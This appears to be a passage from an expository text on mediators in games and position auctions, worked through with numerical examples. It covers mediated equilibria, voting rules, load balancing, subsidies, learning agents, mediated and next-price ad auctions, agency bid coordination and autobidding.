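Many results concern symmetric games, where everyone has the same actions and the players' names don't affect the payoffs. Tennenholtz reports that a symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the largest possible total payoff if the cooperative game derived from it has a nonempty core. Without that condition, a mediator can still achieve the largest total and guard against joint deviations by groups of up to k players if k! divides the number of players n. For example, Tennenholtz notes that the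 Israeli parliament has 120 members, or 5!, so the result covers groups of up to five.

To see why, let the mediator choose an efficient outcome and assign the roles at random, so each player expects the same amount m. Suppose some group of s players, with s at most k, could guarantee its members more than m on average, whatever the others did. The condition on k! ensures that s divides n, so we could split all the players into groups of size s and let each group play this way. Together they would earn more than the largest possible total, which is impossible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the players who stay therefore have a lottery that holds the leavers to an average of at most m, so at least one leaver doesn't gain.

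With three players, the theorem doesn't cover two of them refusing the mediator together. Suppose three people each pick one of ten rooms, and if exactly two end up in the same room, they split a prize of 1. A mediator could put a random pair together, which gives each person 1/3 on average. But two of them could refuse, agree on a room and split the prize unless the mediator sends the third person there. If the mediator picks that person's room at random, each of the two expects 0.45. The mediator could prevent this by always putting the same pair together, but the third person would then get nothing.

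The fair plan works if the mediator can see which room the leavers chose, because it can then send the third person there and spoil the prize. Ola Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call this kind of third party a routing mediator, after network routers, which can read where messages are going. It offers a contract that states how it will act on behalf of those who sign, depending on what everyone else does. *Routing Mediators* shows that such mediators can make fair and efficient outcomes stable in a very wide class of games, even against groups whose deviation would help some members and hurt none.

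The same limits apply to voting rules. In an example from Peleg and Procaccia's *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, three voters rank five candidates. A first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on. If everyone votes honestly, b beats a by 9 points to 8. The first voter, who prefers a, can make a win by moving b from second place to last. A mediator voting on behalf of the other two can threaten to put e, everyone's last choice, at the top of both ballots if the first voter refuses to take part. Then e would win, so the first voter does better to stay honest.

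The threat can fail against a group. Suppose five voters choose by plurality and their first choices are a, a, b, c and d, so a wins. If the last three all rank a last, they can refuse together and vote for b, and the other two can't stop b from winning.

Peleg and Procaccia look for voting rules in which a mediator can always make honest voting stable, even against groups of voters who deviate together. One family of such rules gives each candidate a quota, and the quotas add up to one more than the number of voters. When enough voters rank a candidate last to fill its quota, the rule removes the candidate along with that many of those voters, and repeats this until one candidate is left. In the plurality example, suppose that voters 1 and 2 rank d last, a and b have quotas of 2, and c and d have quotas of 1. The rule can remove a with voters 3 and 4, then d with voter 1. Voter 2 ranks c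 below b, so c goes next and b wins.

In *Implementation by Mediated Equilibrium*, Peleg and Procaccia (2007) ask which rules a game can implement, the question Maskin monotonicity addresses for Nash equilibrium. They completely characterize the rules that are implementable in strong mediated equilibrium. These include some important rules that no game can implement in strong equilibrium without a mediator.

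### How much efficiency a mediator recovers

Davis and colleagues measure the gain in load-balancing games. Each player has a job to run on one of several machines, and a machine takes longer when its load is larger. The social cost is the sum of the players' waiting times, each weighted by job size.

If all jobs have the same size, the game is symmetric, so a mediator can always reach the lowest possible cost. Suppose ten players choose between two machines. The first always takes 1.01. The second takes 1 if all ten use it and 0 otherwise. The second is always quicker for each player, so everyone uses it and the total cost is 10. No adviser can change this, but a mediator can send one randomly chosen player to the first machine and the other nine to the second, for a total cost of 1.01. If anyone refuses, the mediator sends all its clients to the second machine, so the player who refused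 waits at least 1 instead of 0.101 on average.

Jobs of different sizes can make the lowest cost unreachable. Suppose a light job has size 1 and a heavy one has size 2.41. The fast machine's waiting time equals its load, and the slow machine takes 3.83 times as long for the same load.

| | Light job waits | Heavy job waits | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the fast machine | 3.41 | 3.41 | 11.66 |
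| Light job on the slow machine | 3.83 | 2.41 | 9.66 |

The light job's owner would never authorize a mediator that always put the job on the slow machine, because the wait on the fast one is at most 3.41. The mediator could sometimes swap the two jobs, but the heavy job would then wait 9.24 on the slow machine. Swapping often enough to satisfy the light job's owner would cancel the entire saving from separating the jobs. The best mediated equilibrium therefore has a cost 1.2071 times the minimum, or (1 + √2)/2 exactly. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two jobs and two machines when waiting times are proportional to load.

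With more jobs, the ratio never exceeds 2.618, but the paper has no example above 1.2071. If waiting times can depend on load in any way, mediators have no better worst-case guarantee than Nash equilibrium, and the ratio can be as high as the total size of the jobs divided by the size of the smallest. The results also depend on the measure of cost. If only the longest wait matters, the best Nash equilibrium is already optimal, so a mediator cannot improve on it.

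### Adding payments

A mediator may be able to change how players behave by promising payments it never has to make. Tennenholtz gives an example in which two players each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A player alone on the fast provider gets 6, and one alone on the slow provider gets 4. If both choose the same provider, they get 3 each on the fast one or 2 each on the slow one. To get them to split up, the mediator promises a payment of 10 to player 1 if both choose the fast provider, and to player 2 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then best for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and the slow one is best for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so they split up and the mediator pays nothing.

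This is free only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not. A cooperating player would gain 2 by defecting, so the mediator has to pay each player 2 when both cooperate. The total payoff rises from 2 to 8, and the mediator spends 4.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz combine promised payments with a routing mediator in games where all players have the same actions and those who choose the same action get the same payoff. Without spending any money, the mediator can bring about the outcome that is best for the worst-off player. It can also make that outcome so stable that no group can find a joint action that is better for all its members, whatever the other players do. The outcome need not be efficient, though. With the light and heavy jobs, the mediator puts both on the fast machine, at a cost 21% above the minimum.

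Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, asks what a small budget can achieve. Zhang defines a game's efficiency as the average payoff in its best Nash equilibrium divided by the best average payoff that any combination of actions gives. The main example is this game:

| | Player 2: action 0 | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
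| Player 1: action 1 | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: action 2 | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The equilibria have payoffs (1, 2) and (3, 1). The better one averages 2 out of a possible 100, so the efficiency is 2%.

With a budget of 1, the mediator can promise to pay player 1 the full budget if player 1 chooses action 0 and player 2 chooses action 1. Player 1 then gets 1, and no other action would give player 1 more. Player 2 gets 102. This outcome is now an equilibrium with an average payoff of 51, so the efficiency is 51%. Zhang leaves the subsidy out of the average. With a budget of 4, the mediator can pay each player 2 if both choose action 0. Each then gets 102 and can't gain by switching, so the efficiency is 100%.

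Efficiency never falls as the budget grows, because the mediator doesn't have to use the extra money. But efficiency rises in jumps, and a budget of 3.99 achieves no more than a budget of 1. A government could recover its subsidy from taxes. In Zhang's example of a 5% tax, it collects 0.20 without the subsidy. With a subsidy of 4, it collects 10 and has 6 left after paying the subsidy.

This measure covers only the best equilibrium. The two original equilibria remain after the mediator promises the money, and the players might end up in one of them. With a budget of 1, player 1 would also prefer the old equilibrium worth 3.

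### Learning agents

Researchers have also trained mediators alongside software agents that learn by trial and error. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that two agents who had learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma authorized a mediator about 96% of the time when offered one. In a game where ten agents could contribute to a public good, a mediator trained only to maximize its clients' total payoff achieved almost nothing, because agents preferred to stay out and benefit from the others' contributions. When the training also penalized the mediator for making it profitable to stay out, the agents reached 83% of the maximum reward. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a mediator with a separate objective for each agent. Later experiments use large language models, which don't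 need to be trained for each game. Tewolde and colleagues found that six such models consistently defected in four social dilemmas, and that mediators and contracts were the most effective ways to get them to cooperate. In Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), 18 language-model agents voted on how their mediator should act, then traded goods in a simulated market. Mediation did best of the eight arrangements tested. The most damaging attack by hostile agents cut the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse.

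## When can a mediator produce the efficient outcome in an existing auction?

In the previous section's games, the mediator knew the players' payoffs, so it could announce a full plan in advance. Bidders in an auction usually know only their own values, so a mediator has to ask them for those values before it can act. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, extend mediators to games with this kind of private information and apply them to auctions of ranked positions, such as the advertising slots on a search page. Each advertiser can bid directly or report a value to the mediator, which bids on the advertiser's behalf. The auction's rules stay the same.

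### The next-price auction

In a position auction, everyone knows how many clicks each position brings, there are more advertisers than positions, and higher bidders get higher positions. Position auctions differ in their payment rules. In the next-price auction, the one Google introduced for search, each winner pays the next bid down for every click. In the VCG version, the price per click of position j is

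pⱼ = [bⱼ₊₁(αⱼ − αⱼ₊₁) + bⱼ₊₂(αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ₊₂) + … + bₘ₊₁αₘ]/αⱼ,

where m is the number of positions, αⱼ is the number of clicks in position j, and bₖ is the k-th highest bid. This is a weighted average of the lower bids. In the earlier example, with positions that bring 2 clicks and 1 click and advertisers who value a click at 12, 10 and 8, the VCG prices are 9 and 8.

The next-price auction isn't truthful, and an advertiser's best bid depends on what its rivals bid. The first advertiser should take the second position if its rivals bid 11 and 8, but the top position if they bid 9 and 8. If it doesn't know its rivals' values, it can't tell which case it is in.

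The outcome can be inefficient even if the advertisers know one another's values. Suppose the second and third advertisers bid their true values of 10 and 8, and the first bids 8.50. The second advertiser gets the top position and gains 2(10 − 8.50) = 3, more than the 2 it would gain one place lower. The first advertiser gains 12 − 8 = 4, and would also gain 4 by outbidding the second. The third could get a position only at a loss. No advertiser can gain by changing its bid, but the total value is 32 instead of the maximum of 34.

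### Turning reports into bids

The mediator for the next-price auction follows two rules:

- If every advertiser reports a value, the mediator calculates the VCG prices. It bids the top position's price for the second-ranked advertiser, the second position's price for the third-ranked one, and so on. For the first-ranked advertiser, it bids slightly more than the top price.
- If anyone bids directly, the mediator bids the reported values of its clients.

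With reports of 12, 10 and 8, the mediator bids 9.01, 9 and 8. The next-price auction then charges 9 per click for the top position and 8 for the second, as the VCG mechanism would. The bids are also in the right order, because VCG prices never rise down the page. The top price, for example, is a weighted average of the second-highest value and the second position's price, which is never more than the third-highest value.

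The next table compares what each advertiser gains through the mediator with what it could gain by bidding directly while the others use the mediator.

| Advertiser | Gain through the mediator | Rivals' bids if it bids directly | Gain from taking the top position | Gain from taking the second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 12 | 2(12 − 9) = 6 | 10 and 8 | 2(12 − 10) = 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Value 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 12 and 8 | 2(10 − 12) = −4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
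| Value 8 | 0 | 12 and 10 | 2(8 − 12) = −8 | 8 − 10 = −2 |

No advertiser gains by bidding directly. A direct bidder pays the next value below its position, which is at least the VCG price of that position. It could have gotten the same position at the VCG price by lying to the mediator, and since the VCG mechanism is truthful, that lie would not have helped either.

The mediator is also individually rational, meaning that an advertiser that reports its true value can't lose money, whatever the others do. If somebody bids directly, the mediator bids each client's true value, and the next-price auction never charges more than the bid. Without this requirement, mediators would be easy to design. A mediator could threaten to bid 100 and 99 for its two clients whenever the third advertiser didn't use it. The first client would then pay 99 for each click, which might be worth only 10 to it. Ashlagi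 and colleagues reject such threats as unrealistic.

Using the mediator is an equilibrium, but an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding directly. If the rivals bid 11 and 8 directly, the mediator bids 12 for the first advertiser, which gains 2. The advertiser would gain 4 by bidding 9 itself. The mediator also doesn't remove the inefficient equilibrium with bids of 8.50, 10 and 8. When the other two advertisers bid directly, using the mediator is the same as bidding one's true value, and none of the three would gain by doing that.

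### Three conditions on the auction

The main theorem covers auctions that rank advertisers by their bids, treat them alike apart from ties, and never charge anyone more than their bid. An individually rational mediator can implement the VCG outcome in such an auction if three conditions hold:

1. The price of each position depends only on the bids ranked below it.
2. For any list of values, some combination of bids makes the auction produce the VCG allocation and prices.
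3. The payment scheme is monotone, so the price of each position never falls when bids rise.

The proof uses a different mediator. If everyone reports, the mediator submits the bids that exist under the second condition. If exactly one advertiser stays out, the mediator pretends that this advertiser reported the highest value and bids for the others accordingly. If two or more stay out, it bids its clients' reported values.

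Suppose the first advertiser stays out of the next-price auction. The mediator pretends that this advertiser's value is above 10, calculates prices of 9 and 8, and bids those amounts for the other two. The first advertiser can take the top position at 9 per click or the second at 8, the same prices it would face in the VCG mechanism. If the second advertiser stays out instead, the mediator pretends that its value is above 12, calculates prices of 10 and 8, and bids those amounts for the other two. The second advertiser could then take the top position at 10 per click, but it would gain nothing at that price.

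The first condition makes this work for other payment rules. Whichever position the outsider wins, its price depends only on the bids below it, which the mediator has set to produce the VCG price. Suppose instead that the top position costs a quarter of the winner's own bid and the second costs the whole of the winner's own bid. This auction meets the other two conditions. For values of 12, 10 and 8, bids of 36, 8 and 4 produce the VCG prices of 9 and 8. But if the second advertiser doesn't use the mediator and wins the top position, the higher of the other two bidders pays its own bid. The mediator therefore can't bid more than 12 for either client without risking a loss for that client. The second advertiser can bid 13, pay 3.25 per click and gain 2(10 − 3.25) = 13.50, instead of the 2 it would gain by using the mediator.

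The second condition is necessary because a mediator can't obtain a result that no bids produce. Suppose the top position costs the next bid and the second position costs half the next bid. If all three advertisers value a click at 8, both VCG prices are 8. The third-highest bid must then be 16 and the second-highest must be 8, which is impossible. If the discount applies to the top position instead, bids of 17, 16 and 8 produce the VCG prices. For auctions that divide the next bid by a fixed number for each position, a suitable mediator exists if and only if these numbers never rise from one position to the next one down.

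Ashlagi and colleagues also settle the case in which each price is a single lower bid, such as the bid two places below. The bid that sets the price must be further down the ranking for each lower position, and there must be enough advertisers for that bid to exist. With two positions and each price set by the bid two places below, three advertisers are too few because the second position would be free, but four are enough.

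Monotone payments serve only to protect the mediator's clients, and play no part in keeping advertisers from bidding directly. When an outsider bids less than the mediator pretended it would, some clients move up a position. In the next-price auction, suppose the first advertiser stays out and bids 0.50 while the mediator bids 9 and 8 for the others. The second advertiser moves up to the top position, where the planned price was 9, and the third moves up to the second position, where it was 8. Neither planned price exceeds the client's value. Because the payment scheme is monotone, the outsider's low bid can only lower these prices, here to 8 and 0.50.

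### When payments are not monotone

An auction of three positions with 100, 10 and 1 clicks shows what can go wrong. The top position costs the second-highest bid minus the third-highest, the second costs the average of the third- and fourth-highest bids, and the third costs the fourth-highest bid. Each price depends only on lower bids, but the top price falls when the third-highest bid rises.

This auction can still produce every VCG outcome. Suppose four advertisers value a click at 14, 14, 12 and 1. The VCG prices are 13.69, 10.90 and 1, and we can find bids that produce them by starting with the lowest. The lowest bid must be 1 to set the third price. The next must be 20.80 so that its average with 1 is 10.90, and the one above must be 20.80 + 13.69 = 34.49. The top bid can be anything higher. The advertiser with value 12 gets the third position and gains 12 − 1 = 11.

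If this advertiser stays out, the mediator from the proof treats it as having the highest value. The mediator then bids 38.27 and 24.40 for the two advertisers with value 14, and 1 for the last one. These bids keep the outsider from gaining, because the first two positions would cost it 13.87 and 12.70 per click. But if the outsider bids 0.50, the price of the top position becomes 24.40 − 1 = 23.40. A client that honestly reported its value of 14 then loses 9.40 on each of 100 clicks, or 940 in total.

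A more cautious mediator could not avoid this. It has to bid exactly 1 for the last advertiser. If it bid more, the outsider could bid slightly less than that but more than 1, and the last advertiser would pay more than its value for the third position. If it bid less, the outsider could get the third position for less than 1. When the outsider bids below 1, the top price is the second client's bid minus 1, so raising that bid above 15 would risk a loss for the client on top. But if the bid is at most 15, the outsider can match it and, under the auction's fixed order for breaking ties, take the second position for at most (15 + 1)/2 = 8 per click. The outsider then gains at least 10(12 − 8) = 40 instead of 11. Ashlagi and colleagues rule out the other orderings of the mediator's bids by similar arguments, so the mediator cannot both protect its clients and keep the outsider from gaining.

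### Paying one's own bid

In the early 2000s, the search company Overture charged advertisers what they bid. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* describes this design as naturally unstable, because advertisers who can adjust their bids often have no reason to state their true values.

When only one position is for sale, a mediator can produce the efficient outcome in the pay-your-bid auction. If Ana reports a value of 10 and Ben reports 7, the mediator bids 7 for Ana and 3.50 for Ben, so Ana wins and pays 7. If Ben bids on his own, the mediator bids 10 for Ana, and Ben can win only by paying at least 10. If Ana bids on her own, the mediator bids 7 for Ben, and Ana has to pay at least 7 to win.

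With several positions, no mediator can implement the VCG outcome in this auction, not even one that exposes its clients to losses. Suppose the positions bring 2 clicks and 1 click, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 5 and 5. Both VCG prices are 5 per click, so both winners have to bid 5. The advertiser with value 10 should get the top position, but the tie-breaking rule may give it to the other winner. Lowering the second winner's bid would break the tie but make its price too low.

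Real auctions often give priority to the bid that arrived first. The mediator can submit the bids one at a time, from the highest reported value to the lowest, and wait for each to be recorded. The advertiser with value 10 gets the top position because its bid of 5 arrives first. This lets an individually rational mediator implement the VCG outcome in every pay-your-bid position auction. For values of 12, 10 and 8, the mediator bids 9, 8 and 4. If an advertiser stays out, the mediator bids its clients' true values, and a client that pays its own value breaks even. If the advertiser with value 12 stayed out, it would have to pay at least 10 per click for the top position or 8 for the second, and would gain at most 4 instead of 6.

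The impossibility therefore comes from how the model handles exact ties. The theorem is false without any one of its three conditions, but a particular auction can violate one and still have a mediator. The pay-your-bid auction violates the first condition because each price depends on the winner's own bid. *Mediators in Position Auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2007), an earlier conference version, gives a separate set of sufficient conditions for auctions that break ties by arrival time. These conditions allow a price to depend on the winner's own bid as well as on lower bids.

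### What the mediator has to know

Search engines usually multiply each bid by a quality score before ranking the advertisers. The results carry over if we multiply the values by the same scores, and the mediator then implements a weighted version of the VCG outcome. This outcome is efficient if the score measures how many clicks an ad attracts relative to other ads. If the score reflects another of the search engine's goals, the weights favor some advertisers over others, as in an affine maximizer.

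The mediator also needs accurate click numbers. Suppose it believes that the positions bring 2 clicks and 1 click, but the second really brings 1.8. It still sets prices of 9 and 8. The first advertiser gains 2(12 − 9) = 6 by telling the truth, but 1.8(12 − 8) = 7.20 by reporting 9 and getting the second position. The VCG mechanism has the same weakness. In *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification*, Dütting, Fischer and Parkes compare the auctions when the seller's estimates of the positions' worth are wrong. When advertisers know one another's values, the next-price auction has an efficient equilibrium in every case where the VCG mechanism has one, and in some others too. When they don't, and their values come from the same distribution, the pay-your-bid auction has the same advantage over the VCG mechanism. A mediator that turns one of these auctions into the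 VCG mechanism may therefore make it less tolerant of wrong estimates.

A mediator also has difficulty when one bid covers many searches, as when an advertiser bids on "dog food" and its ad also competes in searches for "pet food". The right bid in the next-price auction depends on the rivals in each search, so the mediator would need to bid separately in each one. Varian and Harris point out that under the VCG mechanism, an advertiser can simply report its average value per visitor.

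### Bidding rings and the seller's revenue

A third party that coordinates competitors' bids looks like a bidding ring, a group of buyers who agree not to compete in order to keep prices low. In the example, the seller receives 2 · 9 + 8 = 26 with the mediator, while truthful bids in the next-price auction would bring in 2 · 10 + 8 = 28. Varian and Harris bound the seller's revenue in equilibria where no advertiser prefers another position at its price. Here the range is 26 to 32, so the seller's revenue with the mediator is the lowest in that range.

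Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but reply that a search engine gives up revenue in the short term and may earn more later because advertisers are more satisfied. They offer no evidence for this long-term gain. They also note that search engines offer mediation services themselves. A search engine that wanted the VCG outcome could instead adopt the VCG mechanism, as Facebook did, but they respond that changing an established auction is difficult.

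Myerson's lemma gives a better defense. Any mediator that makes truthful reporting optimal, produces the efficient allocation and charges losers nothing must charge the VCG prices. It can lower prices further only if it can transfer money between its clients. The bidding rings that economists had studied earlier could make such transfers, so they could pay losers not to compete.

Unlike this mediator, real marketing agencies bid for only some of the advertisers in an auction and may learn their clients' values in the ordinary course of business, so the lemma does not protect the seller. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, model an agency that maximizes its clients' total profit but can't pay them, and whose clients may leave and bid on their own.

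The main example has four positions that bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and five advertisers who value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without an agency, the VCG mechanism and the usual equilibrium of the next-price auction both earn the seller 96. If one agency represents the advertisers with values 5 and 3, then under the VCG mechanism it cuts the second client's bid from 3 to 2, the lowest bid that keeps that client ahead of the next advertiser, and revenue falls to 86.

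In the next-price auction, revenue falls further, to 82. The agency cuts the bid of the client with value 3 from 2.30 to 1.60, which lowers the price of the second position and costs the seller 7. In the usual equilibrium, the independent advertiser in that position bids the price at which it would be indifferent between its position and the top one. Because its position is now cheaper, it lowers its bid from 3.15 to 2.80. That bid sets the price of the top position, which the agency's other client holds, so the seller loses another 7.

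In this model, the VCG mechanism stays efficient when an agency takes part, but the next-price auction may not. In another example, with eight advertisers and seven positions, an agency bids low for one client, which lowers the price of the position just above. An independent advertiser with a value of 10.30 per click moves down to that position, and the agency's other client, with a value of 10.20, moves into the higher position the independent left. The two positions differ by 10 clicks, so the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 out of a total value of about 1,671.

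Competition between agencies doesn't always help the seller. If the agency in the main example represents everyone except the advertiser with value 3, revenue is 60. If one agency represents the two highest-value advertisers and another represents the two lowest, revenue recovers to 88. But if one agency represents the first and fourth advertisers and the other represents the second and fifth, no stable set of bids exists, and the agencies may keep changing their bids in cycles.

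Two studies estimate how much revenue the seller loses. Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, examine a major search engine's auctions for 71 popular keywords around the end of 2010, in each of which a single agency represented two advertisers. They detect coordinated bids for 55% of the keywords and estimate that coordination cost the search engine at most between 5.3% and 10.4% of revenue. About three quarters of that loss comes from independent advertisers who lowered their bids in response. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From mad men to maths men*, use nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions and estimate that the average rise in concentration from mergers among intermediaries cut Google's revenue by about 11%.

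Both studies measure revenue, not total value, and moving money from a search engine to advertisers doesn't affect efficiency. But some of the agencies' methods could reduce total value. The American Economic Association's summary *The rise of advertising giants in the attention economy* (2021) gives the example of an agency that represents Marriott and Sheraton and has each chain bid only on searches for its own name. A traveler who searches for one chain then doesn't see an ad for the other, even if that ad would have been worth more than the one shown.

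The law doesn't treat the agencies' bidding as collusion, because each agency acts on its own to maximize its profits. The 2023 study mentions a possible exception for advertisers who hire a common agency with the explicit intent of coordinating their bids. A mediator like the one Ashlagi and colleagues propose comes close to this exception, because every advertiser would sign up knowing how the mediator coordinates bids.

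### Automated bidding

Software that works for a single advertiser now does much of this bidding. The advertiser sets a target, such as at least a dollar of value for each dollar spent, and the program looks for the bids that bring the most value while meeting it. The program is not a mediator, because it doesn't coordinate with its rivals. It also doesn't maximize value minus payments, as quasilinear utility assumes, so the usual argument that a second-price auction is efficient doesn't apply.

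Suppose a search engine sells two keywords in separate second-price auctions. Ana values "lamp" at 10 and "desk" at 1, and Ben values "desk" at 10 and "lamp" at nothing. Each uses a bidding program that must keep total payments no higher than the total value won. Ana gets "lamp" for free because nobody else wants it, so her program can multiply her values by 11 and bid 11 for "desk". She wins it at Ben's bid of 10, and the two keywords together are worth 11 to her. Ben's program can't outbid hers, because "desk" would then cost him 11 and is worth only 10 to him. The total value is 11, but it would be 20 if Ben won "desk".

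The outcome can't get much worse than this. Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2019 that every equilibrium between such programs achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare. When bidders have only return targets, liquid welfare is the same as total value. For bidders with budgets, *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) describes it as the most a seller could extract from them in payments.

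Some equilibria produce more total value than others, so a platform might try to steer the programs to a good one. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, prove that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose total value is within any factor smaller than 2 of the best equilibrium's. Even deciding whether some equilibrium achieves noticeably more than half of the maximum total value is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest cases and don't measure how much value typical auctions lose.

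If the seller knows each bidder's value to within a known accuracy γ, where 1 is perfect, it can use its estimates as reserve prices, and the limit of 2 falls to 2/(1 + γ). With an accuracy of 0.8, the seller in the example could charge Ana 8 for "lamp". That would leave her only 2 of spare value, enough to win about 22% of the searches for "desk" at Ben's price. The total value would be 18, or 90% of the maximum, which matches the formula.

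How the advertiser states its target also matters. Anagnostides and colleagues report a 2017 result by Christopher Wilkens and colleagues that the next-price auction is truthful when the target applies to each item separately instead of to total spending. Suppose the three advertisers with values 12, 10 and 8 each want as many clicks as possible but won't pay more than their value for any click. If the first advertiser bids 12, it gets the top position at 10 per click. The second would have to pay 12 for that position, and the third can't afford either position. All three do best by bidding their values, so the next-price auction produces the efficient order without a mediator.
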